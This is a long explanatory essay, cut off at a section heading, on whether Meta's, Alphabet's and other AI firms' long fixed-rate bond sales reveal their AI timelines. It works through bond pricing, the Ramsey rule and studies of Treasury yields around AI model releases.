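# Debt maturity and fixed-rate borrowing by AI firms as evidence of their AI timelines

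## The question and the terms needed to follow it

On October 30, 2025, Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, borrowed $30 billion by selling bonds in six parts. The part with the longest term, according to Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), is $4.5 billion of notes that pay 5.750% a year until November 15, 2065. The day before, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that some expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years, and others in five years, seven or longer. He said Meta would build computing capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases".

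Within two days, Meta prepared for a technology that might upend the economy in a few years and promised its lenders a fixed payment every six months for forty years. What can an outsider learn from that promise about how seriously Meta takes the technology?

The question also applies to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’* (Gerut, 2026) puts their new bonds at about $121 billion in 2025, up from $40 billion in 2020. Some economists argue that if AI transforms the economy, interest rates will rise sharply. A company that expects this would do well to borrow now, long-term and at a fixed rate, and long fixed-rate bonds make up much of what the hyperscalers have sold. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether that expectation is connected to their borrowing, so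 anyone making the argument has to build it from research on its parts and, where that runs out, from arithmetic and ordinary reasoning.

### How a bond works, on one $1,000 piece

A bond is a loan that lenders can resell in pieces. One piece of Meta's 2065 notes, for example, has a *face value* of $1,000, the sum Meta must repay at the end. The *maturity* is the time until that repayment, here forty years. The *coupon* is the yearly interest as a share of face value. Meta's coupon on these notes is 5.750%, or $57.50 a year, half paid in May and half in November.

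The *price* is whatever a buyer pays for the piece, and it need not equal $1,000. The first buyers paid $998.88. Because they paid slightly less than face value, they earn slightly more than the coupon, and their *yield*, the annual return from holding the bond at that price until maturity, is 5.757%. Formally, the yield is the value of y that solves

998.88 = 28.75/(1 + y/2) + 28.75/(1 + y/2)² + … + 28.75/(1 + y/2)⁸⁰ + 1,000/(1 + y/2)⁸⁰

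Each term is one future payment, marked down for the wait. There are eighty half-yearly coupons and one repayment.

If buyers could get 6.757% on similar new bonds the morning after the sale, nobody would pay $998.88 for a piece that yields a point less. The same formula gives a new price of about $861, at which a buyer would earn 6.757%. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, illustrates the general rule that prices of fixed-rate bonds fall when market rates rise. The holder would bear the loss in price, while Meta would still owe $57.50 a year on a loan that would now cost it $67.57 a year to replace.

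*Duration* measures how far a bond's price moves when interest rates change. *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from the US broker regulator FINRA, gives a rule of thumb that a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price when rates rise by one percentage point. The Meta piece has a duration of about 15.6, far below the forty years to maturity, because the coupons return much of the money early. Its price in the example falls somewhat less than the rule predicts, by 14%, because the rule treats the relationship between price and rates as a straight line when it is actually a curve. Meta also sold five-year notes that day, with a duration of about 4.5, and $1,000 of those would have lost only about $43 from the same rise in rates.

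All of this assumes a *fixed rate*. Interest on *floating-rate* debt follows a market rate, so a one-point rise would add $10 a year to the interest on $1,000 of debt and leave its price roughly unchanged. A company can issue both kinds. In a sale that closed on November 6, 2025, Alphabet issued $500 million of floating-rate notes due in 2028 and $2.75 billion of notes due in 2075 at a fixed 5.7%, according to *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering*, a notice of the deal by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

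Lenders charge a company more interest than the US government because a company is more likely to default. On the day of Meta's sale, the benchmark government bond, a Treasury due in 2055, yielded 4.657%, and Meta's forty-year notes yielded 1.10 percentage points more. That gap, called the *credit spread*, costs Meta $11 a year on our $1,000. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported a spread of 1.07 points on Alphabet's fifty-year notes. Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) reported that Oracle, whose credit rating is two steps above junk, paid a spread of 1.37 points on a forty-year bond that September. A spread can widen while government yields stay the same, for instance if lenders lose confidence in data centers.

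The 5.757% is a *nominal* rate, which is not adjusted for inflation. The *real interest rate* is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, so if lenders expect inflation of 2.5% a year, it is about 3.3%. The theory about AI concerns real rates, but Meta's promised payments are in nominal dollars. If AI raised real rates and also lowered expected inflation by making goods cheaper, the nominal rate would rise by less than the real one.

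Meta's forty-year bonds yielded 1.53 points more than its five-year notes, which yielded 4.226%. A wider credit spread accounts for 0.60 points of the difference, and higher Treasury yields account for the other 0.93. Adrian, Crump and colleagues (2014), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divided Treasury yields into two components that can be estimated but not directly observed. These are the path investors expect short-term rates to take and the *term premium*, which pays investors for the risk that short-term rates will stray from that path. The yield on long-term debt therefore already includes some expected rise in rates, plus a charge for insurance against rate changes. Meta will pay less than a company that borrows for five years at a time only if rates rise by more than its forty-year yield allows for.

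### Why look at debt instead of speeches

A *timeline* is a belief about when transformative AI will arrive, expressed as a single date or as a probability, such as "a 50% chance by 2032". *Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in an online essay that they later turned into an academic paper, use the term in about that sense and set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, require only a large and lasting effect on living standards.

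Zuckerberg's remarks do not show when he expects superintelligence. He argued that if it comes soon, Meta will have the computers for it, and if it comes late, the same computers will improve the advertising business. In the worst case, he said, Meta would slow its building for a while and grow into what it has. A chief executive could say all this while holding almost any view of when superintelligence will arrive. Executives also have reasons to sound confident about AI, such as recruiting researchers or defending a budget.

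Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want or believe from choices that require them to give something up. Chow and colleagues apply the idea to timelines. They argue that someone who sincerely expects transformative AI soon should consider betting money on a rise in real rates, or borrowing while rates are low. They address traders and philanthropists in the essay, and do not take the further step of applying the same test to a company's treasury department.

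Meta pays about $70 million more a year on $4.5 billion by borrowing for forty years instead of five, because the forty-year coupon is $15.50 higher on every $1,000. Meta also cannot easily refinance if rates fall. It may repay early, but until May 2065 it would owe the holders a "make-whole" sum, calculated from Treasury yields at the time, to compensate them for the payments they lose.

AI spending also puts companies' money at stake, and there is far more evidence of this kind. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Meta's shares dropped by as much as 14% on the day of the bond sale, as shareholders took in how much the company planned to spend on AI. But a data center budget mainly shows that managers expect customers for computing power, while a decision to fix an interest rate until 2065 bears on interest rates across the whole economy, which transformative AI would affect if the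 theory is right.

### From the bond to the belief in four links

The inference runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI would raise interest rates.
2. Higher rates reward a borrower who already has long-term debt at a fixed rate.
3. Firms have this in mind when they choose the maturity of their debt, and when they choose between fixed and floating rates.
4. A firm's choice of long fixed-rate debt therefore reveals a belief that transformative AI is coming.

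Any of the four links can fail. Published work supports the first two, but in the case of AI the other two rest on reasoning alone.

Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect to be much richer soon, or who expect AI to kill them, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract loans. But Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term US government yields fell around them, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for weeks. This does not refute the theory, because yields might fall on news of progress and still rise sharply once growth takes off. Even so, a corporate treasurer who watched how bonds traded on AI news in those years would have had little reason to conclude that AI was making borrowing more expensive.

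The second link is nearly arithmetic, as the $57.50 and the $67.57 show, but it fails if the firm has exchanged its fixed rate for a floating one. A borrower can sell a forty-year fixed-rate bond and still end up with floating-rate debt by using an interest-rate swap, a contract that exchanges fixed payments for floating ones or the reverse. Banks often do this. AI borrowers tend to keep the fixed rate, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*, which draws on research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The link also fails if rates rise no further than the price of long debt already allows for.

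Ordinary corporate finance complicates the third link. A data center's chips may need replacing every few years, but its building, land and power connections can last 20 to 30, and companies that build them have a strong reason to fix their funding for as long, as a Reuters report explains in BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*. A toll-road operator would have the same reason. Life insurers and corporate pension funds are the traditional buyers of very long bonds, Gerut notes, and a company may sell forty-year notes partly because those buyers are asking for them.

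The remaining step is to infer a belief from the choice. Even if Meta's finance staff fixed the rate because they feared higher rates, they could have been worried about government deficits, inflation, or a wider credit spread for Meta once lenders became reluctant to finance more data centers. They could also have had no forecast and wanted insurance, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. It is also unclear whose belief the choice would reflect, since the chief executive who talks about superintelligence probably doesn't decide how to split the debt between thirty-year and forty-year notes.

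### Two opposite readings

On one reading, the hyperscalers are locking in low interest rates before AI pushes rates up, and they can do so because their managers see more of the technology than bond buyers do. Lenders' expectations seem to fit this reading. When Alphabet sold a hundred-year bond in February 2026, GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) concluded that investors "clearly do not believe interest rates will rise any time soon". If rates rise for any reason, these investors could lose a great deal. Austria sold a hundred-year bond in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%. By the time of Alphabet's sale, the Austrian bond's yield had risen to 3.68%, and bidders offered 58.60 for each 100 of face value.

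The other reading starts from the bond's maturity date. A company that plans its repayments for 2065 seems to expect that Meta will still exist then and will have ordinary uses for the money in the meantime. Forty years of growth at 30% a year would make the economy about 36,000 times as large, while growth at 2% would slightly more than double it. A firm confident of 30% growth, and of its own place in that economy, should expect to be able to repay $4.5 billion easily within a decade or so. It could borrow through five-year notes until then and pay $70 million a year less. Paying extra to borrow until 2065 makes more sense for a firm that expects to earn normal profits from long-lived buildings and expects debts to remain a burden for a long time.

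Both readings are plausible, and a single bond is consistent with either, but they predict different borrowing over time. If managers were rushing to lock in rates, they should have moved toward longer debt as AI improved and their timelines shortened, whereas if they expected an ordinary future, they should have kept borrowing much as before.

Meta's bond sales offer a small test. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta sold $10 billion of bonds, and $1.5 billion of them, or 15%, had a forty-year maturity, according to its *Pricing Term Sheet* (2022). In its next sale, in May 2023, the share was 21%. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2023) lists a 5.750% coupon on those forty-year notes, the same as in 2025. In October 2025, when Zuckerberg was talking about superintelligence, the share was 15% again. Three sales by one company are thin evidence, and the dollar amount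 of forty-year bonds sold tripled between the first and the last. But Meta was already selling forty-year bonds before the AI boom, and the boom did not make it favor them more.

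## How transformative AI could raise or lower interest rates

Meta gains on its forty-year notes only if interest rates rise more than the notes' price already reflects. The theory of saving offers a reason to think AI might cause such a rise. A borrower pays interest to persuade someone else to consume later instead of now, so anything that changes how much people value future money also changes the interest rate. Economists express this relationship in an equation called the Ramsey rule. Much of the disagreement about AI and interest rates is about whose future the equation should describe.

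### The Ramsey rule, term by term

Suppose a person consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. Economists usually model the person's well-being with the utility function u(C) = C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log C when γ is exactly 1. Saving decisions depend on the function's slope, C^(−γ), which is the extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption. An extra dollar adds less well-being the more a person already consumes, and γ, the *aversion to uneven consumption*, determines how fast its value falls. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

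Now let this person lend one dollar at a real interest rate r. Giving up the dollar costs C₀^(−γ). Next year 1 + r dollars come back, each worth C₁^(−γ), and the lender marks them down twice. One markdown is for impatience, ρ, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it comes later. The other is for δ, the chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money. For a whole economy, δ is the annual risk of human extinction. Lending is just worthwhile when

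C₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ)/(1 + ρ) × C₁^(−γ)

If the right side were larger, everyone would want to lend and r would fall. If it were smaller, everyone would want to borrow and r would rise. Write g for the growth of consumption, so that C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, and solve for the interest rate:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

When the numbers are small, this is close to a plain sum, r ≈ ρ + γg + δ.

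Nobody knows next year's consumption, though, so the lender has to average the value of a future dollar over everything that might happen. Poor futures count for more in that average, because dollars are worth more in them. Suppose γ is 2, impatience is 1% and consumption will certainly grow by 10%. The formula gives a real rate of 22%. If consumption will instead either grow by 30% or shrink by 10%, with equal odds, average growth is still 10%, but the rate drops to 11%, because people save to protect themselves against the bad outcome. When growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the correction is ½γ²s², and the full rule is

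r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²s²

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus aversion to uneven consumption (γ) times consumption growth, plus annual extinction risk, minus a term for uncertainty about growth. In ordinary times, with γ at 2 and a standard deviation of consumption growth of 2%, the uncertainty term lowers the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The table works the exact formula at ordinary and at explosive growth, with impatience at 1%, no extinction risk and no uncertainty.

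| Aversion to uneven consumption (γ) | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 70.7% |

The middle row uses the benchmark value from the rough calculation in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). The paper writes the rule with the inverse of γ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and notes that economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. That range is too wide for the rule to predict how high rates would go, but 30% growth would be an enormous shock to rates at every value in it.

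### Why good and catastrophic AI push the same way

Chow and colleagues consider two kinds of transformative AI. *Aligned* AI does what people want and lifts world growth above 30% a year, which raises the interest rate through g. *Unaligned* AI causes human extinction, and the risk of that raises the rate through δ. If growth stays at 2% but people come to see a 5% chance of extinction every year, the 3.0% rate in the middle row rises to 8.4%.

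Real interest rates can be a better guide to expectations about transformative AI than the share prices of AI companies, because they rise whether investors expect prosperity or extinction. Share prices rise with hope but fall with fear of extinction, which would wipe out shares. Even the hopeful case is unclear for shares, since the winning company may be privately owned, a government may seize it, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of its profits. The drawback of using real interest rates is that an outsider who sees them rise cannot tell which outcome investors expect.

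The prediction that transformative AI would raise interest rates holds in several versions of the model. Chow and colleagues find it when they treat the economy as a single household, when people face individual income risks they cannot insure against, and when young and old generations overlap. They also list exceptions. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't change the value of an extra dollar, so rates don't move. The same happens if AI keeps supplying new goods that people badly want. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the whole argument because economic growth "is not really one thing". This objection has some merit, since a person who expects to buy a cure for ageing in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it, however rich the world is by then. Extinction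 risk would raise rates even if growth did not.

Uncertainty is the most important exception for AI, because nobody is sure how much growth AI will bring. Uncertainty about a single year's growth matters little over a long loan, but uncertainty about the growth rate over the next thirty years compounds. In a simplified model in Andrews and Farboodi's appendix, the uncertainty term grows in proportion to the length of the loan. Suppose people come to expect AI to add one point to growth for thirty years, with a standard deviation of two points, and γ is 2. The extra growth would add 2.0 points to the thirty-year real rate and the uncertainty would subtract 2.4, so the rate would fall by 0.4 points.

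### Do real rates follow growth forecasts?

The Ramsey rule predicts that real interest rates rise with growth, but several studies that Andrews and Farboodi review found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues blame the way real rates were measured. Earlier researchers mostly took ordinary bond yields and subtracted a forecast of inflation based on past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected only 2.7%. Short-run data can also hide the link, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy for a while. High rates can then go with low growth, even if high growth brings high rates in the long run.

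They addressed this by using ten-year inflation-linked bonds, government bonds whose payments rise with prices, so the yield is already a real rate. To cover more countries, they also subtracted inflation forecasts, taken from a survey of professional forecasters in 89 countries, from the yields on ordinary government bonds. They then removed an estimate of default risk based on the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. They compared these real rates with the same forecasters' ten-year growth expectations. Each number in the table is the rise in the real rate, in percentage points, that went with one more percentage point of expected growth.

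| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two-year changes | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Five-year changes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

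All sixteen estimates are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates from changes more than those from levels, and the twelve from changes average 0.53. This average is an estimate of γ in the Ramsey rule, and it corresponds to the top row of the earlier table, where 30% growth gives a real rate of about 15%.

Going from 0.53 to 15% is a large extrapolation. To keep outliers from driving the result, the three economists dropped every pair of consecutive surveys in which expected growth moved by more than half a point. Their estimates therefore come largely from small revisions, while transformative AI would be a revision of 28 points. Expected growth also leaves most of the movement in real rates unexplained. It accounts for about a quarter of the differences in the inflation-linked yields and a tenth or less of the changes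 in any of the series. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size for a shock this large is a guess.

The 2023 version described a planned test of whether higher growth forecasts *cause* higher rates, and marked it as in progress. The test would use patent announcements, which shift growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The December 2024 abstract, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states outright that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), who study the long decline and recent recovery of real rates, the latest version holds that rapid growth and existential risk would each raise real rates.

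The evidence that extinction risk would raise interest rates comes mostly from studies of how people respond to news about their own life expectancy. In one study cited by Chow and colleagues, people in Malawi saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In another, people who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people expected the rest of the world to carry on, so it takes theory to get from their choices to interest rates in an economy where people fear extinction. The closest thing to a test comes from the Cold War. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving was lower where more people feared nuclear war, but the correlation is only suggestive.

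### How a chance of AI enters a long-term yield

So far, this section has assumed that everyone knows whether transformative AI is coming. Real bond buyers can only assign it a probability, and that probability moves long-term yields much less than one might think.

A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $1,000 in thirty years costs $412 at a real yield of 3%. If explosive growth starts in ten years, the buyer should discount at 3% for ten years and at 31.3% for the next twenty, which makes the bond worth about $3. If humanity dies out, the bond is worth nothing. A buyer who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI will therefore pay roughly half of $412, or $206, which raises the yield to 5.4% (5.3% if interest compounds continuously). A buyer who sees a 10% chance will pay $371, which raises the yield by 0.36 points to about 3.4%.

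In general, if r₀ is the yield without AI, p the chance that AI arrives before the bond pays, and h the number of years until it does,

1 + y = (1 + r₀) / (1 − p)^(1/h)

This is a special case of a formula in the appendix of Andrews and Farboodi, who model a random date T after which assets stop mattering because humanity is extinct or everyone already has all they want. Investors pay for average payoffs, so a payoff that is worthless in half of all futures can only halve the price. Over thirty years, halving the price adds 2.4 points to the yield. Simply averaging a 3% rate and a 31% rate would instead give 17%.

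| Chance that AI arrives before the bond pays | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 11.2% |

If bond buyers saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, ten-year yields would be far above thirty-year yields. On the day of Meta's sale, however, the thirty-year Treasury yield was 0.93 percentage points above the five-year yield. That is decent evidence against a widespread belief in transformative AI within a few years among the people who set bond prices, at least if they reason according to the Ramsey rule.

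The level of real yields is much weaker evidence against a moderate probability of transformative AI over a long period than against near-certainty that it will arrive soon. To infer the probability from a yield, one has to know what the yield would have been without AI, and nobody does. If the thirty-year real rate would be 3% without AI, an observed rate of 3% implies no chance of transformative AI. If it would be 2%, the same observed rate implies a 25% chance. Chow and colleagues reply that a shock as large as transformative AI should outweigh ageing populations and everything else that moves real rates. That holds if investors are nearly certain of transformative AI, but the effect of a one-in-four chance would be indistinguishable from the effects of those other causes.

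In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview that Halperin recorded at the end of March, one of the topics was why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. The original essay by Chow and colleagues offered two answers: transformative AI is unlikely for thirty to fifty years, or financial markets are badly wrong about it. The arithmetic leaves room for a duller one, in which bond buyers give AI perhaps one chance in ten and the effect is a third of a point that no one can pick out. People in Silicon Valley may sincerely expect much more, but the price of a Treasury bond depends on the views of everyone who might hold it. (Later in 2026 a Reuters columnist thought long yields might finally be responding to AI, though mainly to the cost of building it.)

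### One economist, two opposite forecasts

The Ramsey rule with a single g assumes that growth reaches everybody. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models that drop this assumption, and they predict that interest rates will move in opposite directions.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) starts from the worry that AI will do all the work and its owners will collect the wages. In the model, people don't know when transformative AI will arrive. When it does, AI workers replace human ones, and each household receives a share of them. A parameter λ sets how strongly that share depends on the capital the household owns at that moment. At λ = 0, every household gets an equal share, which amounts to no redistribution. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI workers, and at λ = 2 it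 gets 21% more. After transformative AI arrives, productivity grows at 30% a year.

Everyone wants to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, so everyone saves more. The extra saving lowers the return on capital, but interest rates still rise because capital earns its owner a share of the AI workers and a bond doesn't. As an illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance that AI arrives next year, and that each dollar of capital would then bring a claim worth two dollars. Holding capital carries an expected bonus of about ten cents on the dollar, so nobody will lend unless the loan pays roughly ten percentage points more to make up for it. With λ = 1 and arrival dates based on published AI forecasts, Maresca finds one-year interest rates of 10% to 16%. Without the competition for wealth, they are about 3%, close to what the Ramsey rule gives for his pre-AI growth rate of 1.8%. The extra saving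 gives nobody a larger share of the AI workers, because everyone saves equally.

Those figures rest on forecasts from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, and the forecasting site Metaculus. Maresca notes that the average household probably doesn't share these forecasts. So one-year rates far below 10% don't refute the model, though they suggest that few savers are competing in the way it describes.

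In his later model, by contrast, the safe interest rate falls to almost zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, and yields at every maturity fall slightly. The Breakdown's newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*, which compares the two papers, quotes the mechanism. Workers who live on their wages and can buy only safe assets save more in a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", which raises the price of those assets and lowers the interest rate.

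The Ramsey rule still works here if it is applied to the consumption of whoever buys the bonds. With impatience of 1% and γ = 2, a person whose consumption grows with the economy at 11% a year would lend only at a real rate of about 24%. A worker who expects their consumption to shrink by 0.5% a year would lend at zero. If that worker is the one buying the bonds, the real rate is zero however fast the economy grows.

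Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates in these models depends on whether people who fear for their wages can buy the assets that will gain from AI. In the 2025 model they can, so they avoid bonds, which then have to pay more interest, but in the 2026 model they can't, so they buy bonds instead, which lowers rates. According to The Breakdown, Maresca does not regard the second paper as a correction of the first and thinks the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

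The second assumption may be reasonable for thirty-year Treasuries, even though life insurers and pension funds buy many of them and can also buy shares. These institutions invest on behalf of workers, and frightened workers may well want to put more into annuities and other guaranteed products. Neither model settles what would happen, and a company treasurer who had read both would have no clear reason to expect rates to rise.

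### What yields did when new AI models came out

Theory doesn't settle whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates, so evidence from actual yields matters a lot. Andrews and Farboodi studied yields around the flagship model releases of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models most often led a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. They tracked yields from thirty trading days before each release to thirty after, partly because outside testers had seen some of the models early. To judge whether the falls in yields were bigger than chance would produce, they drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and repeated the analysis each time.

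Over a shorter window of fifteen days either side of a release, ten- to twenty-year Treasury yields fell by more than in about 99% of the random draws. After adjusting for the many maturities tested, the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this large if releases had no effect, was 0.039. Over the full thirty days it was 0.132, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A stricter test, which shifts the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time relative to the release dates, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the two windows, respectively.

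The results are more informative when the releases are split by the change in Metaculus's median forecast of when the first general AI system will appear. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows. For the other 13, the p-values were above 0.7. Inflation-linked yields fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern kept its direction when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases and when they controlled for economic surprises and the mood of the news.

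One weakness is that the release windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 window-days, but the period has only about 800 trading days. The average day therefore falls in more than two windows, and the regression must divide each day's movement among several releases by assuming that their effects add up. The split by forecast helps, since overlap alone would not obviously make yields fall around good news and hold steady around bad news.

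In the Ramsey rule, a fall in yields on news that AI is closer could mean that people expect less growth, or that they see less chance of extinction or limitless plenty. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that real rates for the period between ten and twenty years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points per AI model release. With γ at 2, that implies a fall of either 0.049 points in expected annual growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of extinction or limitless plenty. Over thirty releases, the total is 1.47 points off growth or 2.93 points off that chance. It is hard to believe that three years of faster-than-expected AI progress persuaded investors to expect so much less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi treat the size of the fall as a reason to look for other explanations. They find no sign that rising uncertainty caused it.

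*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 models, including both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. In the fifteen days either side of a typical closed release, long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. They rose by about as much around a typical open release, so the two roughly cancelled out. Björkegren found no meaningful difference according to whether forecasters had moved the arrival of general AI closer, which conflicts with the main result of Andrews and Farboodi. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which both publish their weights, they still found that yields fell around good news, though with less statistical confidence.

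If yields respond differently to open and closed model releases, the technology itself can't be the reason, since both kinds of model work in much the same way. Björkegren raises the possibility that investors care about who collects the gains, which would fit the second of Maresca's models. On this reading, when closed models advance, savers expect a few shareholders to do very well and wage earners to do badly, so they buy bonds out of fear and yields fall. When open models advance, savers expect the gains to spread, and the usual Ramsey effect raises yields. The data cannot confirm this reading. The rise in yields around open releases was also the less robust of his findings, and in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

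Another explanation depends on government finances rather than savers. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would raise US tax revenue and make government debt safer, so good news about AI lowers the extra yield that lenders charge for the risk of lending to the government. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, similarly treats Treasuries as a bet on AI. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long yields around releases came from the term premium and the rest from lower expected short-term rates.

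Andrews and Farboodi tested whether yields fell because US government debt looked safer, and found that the price of insurance on that debt barely moved around the releases. That insurance covers only five years, so its price might not reflect a change in the government's prospects for 2050. But five-year Treasury yields also fell, and worries about 2050 shouldn't affect those much.

Their results show that yields on investment-grade corporate bonds fell around the 17 good-news releases, much as Treasury yields did. Credit spreads widened around the 13 disappointing ones. Hyperscalers and other companies that build data centers therefore had some reason to worry about AI progress slowing down, because lenders became warier of corporate borrowers when releases disappointed. A treasurer with that worry would also want to lock in long-term funding, especially if the AI boom looked uncertain.

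## What a fixed-rate bond gains for its issuer when rates rise

A longer bond keeps today's interest rate for more years, but if rates jump early, extending the maturity beyond about thirty years adds almost nothing to the company's gain. A company with a short timeline therefore usually has little reason to sell the longest bond.

### Five bonds and one jump

When rates rise, a company that has sold a fixed-rate bond gains what its bondholders lose. Let c be the yearly coupon on $100 of face value, y the yield that buyers now demand and n the number of years left. The bond's price is then

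P = (c/y) × (1 − d) + 100 × d, where d = (1 + y/2)^(−2n)

The first part is the value of the remaining coupons, and the second is the value of the final repayment. The factor d is today's value of a dollar due on the maturity date.

Suppose the market rate for Meta's debt jumps by five percentage points, to 10.75%, five years after Meta sold its forty-year notes with a 5.75% coupon. The notes have 35 years left, so the discount factor d at the new rate is 0.0256. For each $100 Meta borrowed, the remaining coupons are worth $52.12 and the repayment is worth $2.56, which gives a price of $54.68. Meta now owes payments worth about $45 less than it borrowed.

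The table repeats the calculation for five maturities, then again for a jump 25 years after the sale. It assumes that each bond sold at face value and that its yield rises by the full five percentage points.

| Maturity at sale | Coupon | Price after a jump in year 5 | Issuer's gain, jump in year 5 | Issuer's gain, jump in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.200% | repaid at 100 | 0 | 0 |
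| 10 years | 4.875% | 80.6 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 30 years | 5.625% | 56.5 | 43.5 | 19.0 |
| 40 years | 5.750% | 54.7 | 45.3 | 36.8 |
| 100 years | 6.125% | 55.1 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

The first four coupons come from Meta's sale in autumn 2025, as listed in BamSEC's *Meta Platforms Inc*, an index of the company's bond contracts. The last is the coupon on the century bond that Alphabet sold in sterling in February 2026, according to The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?*

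Meta gains nothing on the five-year bond because it falls due on the day rates jump, and Meta would have to replace it at about 9.2%. A thirty-year bond gains it $43.50 per $100. A forty-year bond adds less than $2 to that, and the century bond does slightly worse than the forty-year one because its coupon is higher.

The gain levels off because distant payments have little present value once rates are high. As n grows, d shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 100 × J/(c + J), where c and the jump J are both in percentage points. For a 5.75% coupon and a five-point jump, the limit is $46.50, and the gain on the forty-year bond is $45.30.

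So Alphabet's century bond is no better evidence of a short timeline than a thirty-year bond. The extra seventy years benefit Alphabet only if rates jump late (last column), and a company worried about a jump in the 2050s either has a long timeline or is worried about something other than AI.

The reputation of century bonds for extreme sensitivity to interest rates can make them look like a stronger bet than they are. The Daily Economy quotes an estimate that a one-point fall in long-term rates raises the price of a century bond by 40% to 50%, against 15% to 20% for thirty-year debt. The thirty-year figure is about right, but for a century bond with a 6.125% coupon the formula gives a rise of about 19%. An estimate of 40% or more suits a bond like the one Austria sold in 2017 at a yield of 2.1%, whose duration at sale was about 42.

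The ceiling on the gain also depends heavily on the coupon. In August 2020, Alphabet sold $2 billion of notes due in 2060 at 2.25%, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet $10 billion notes offering*. The market-data site TradingView has since listed them at a yield of 5.15%, which implies a price of about $54 per $100 of face value. Alphabet has gained about $46 per $100 from a 2.9-point rise in yield, slightly more than Meta would gain from a five-point rise. A company that borrows at 5.75% has already missed much of what it could have gained by borrowing long in 2020.

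### How likely a jump has to be

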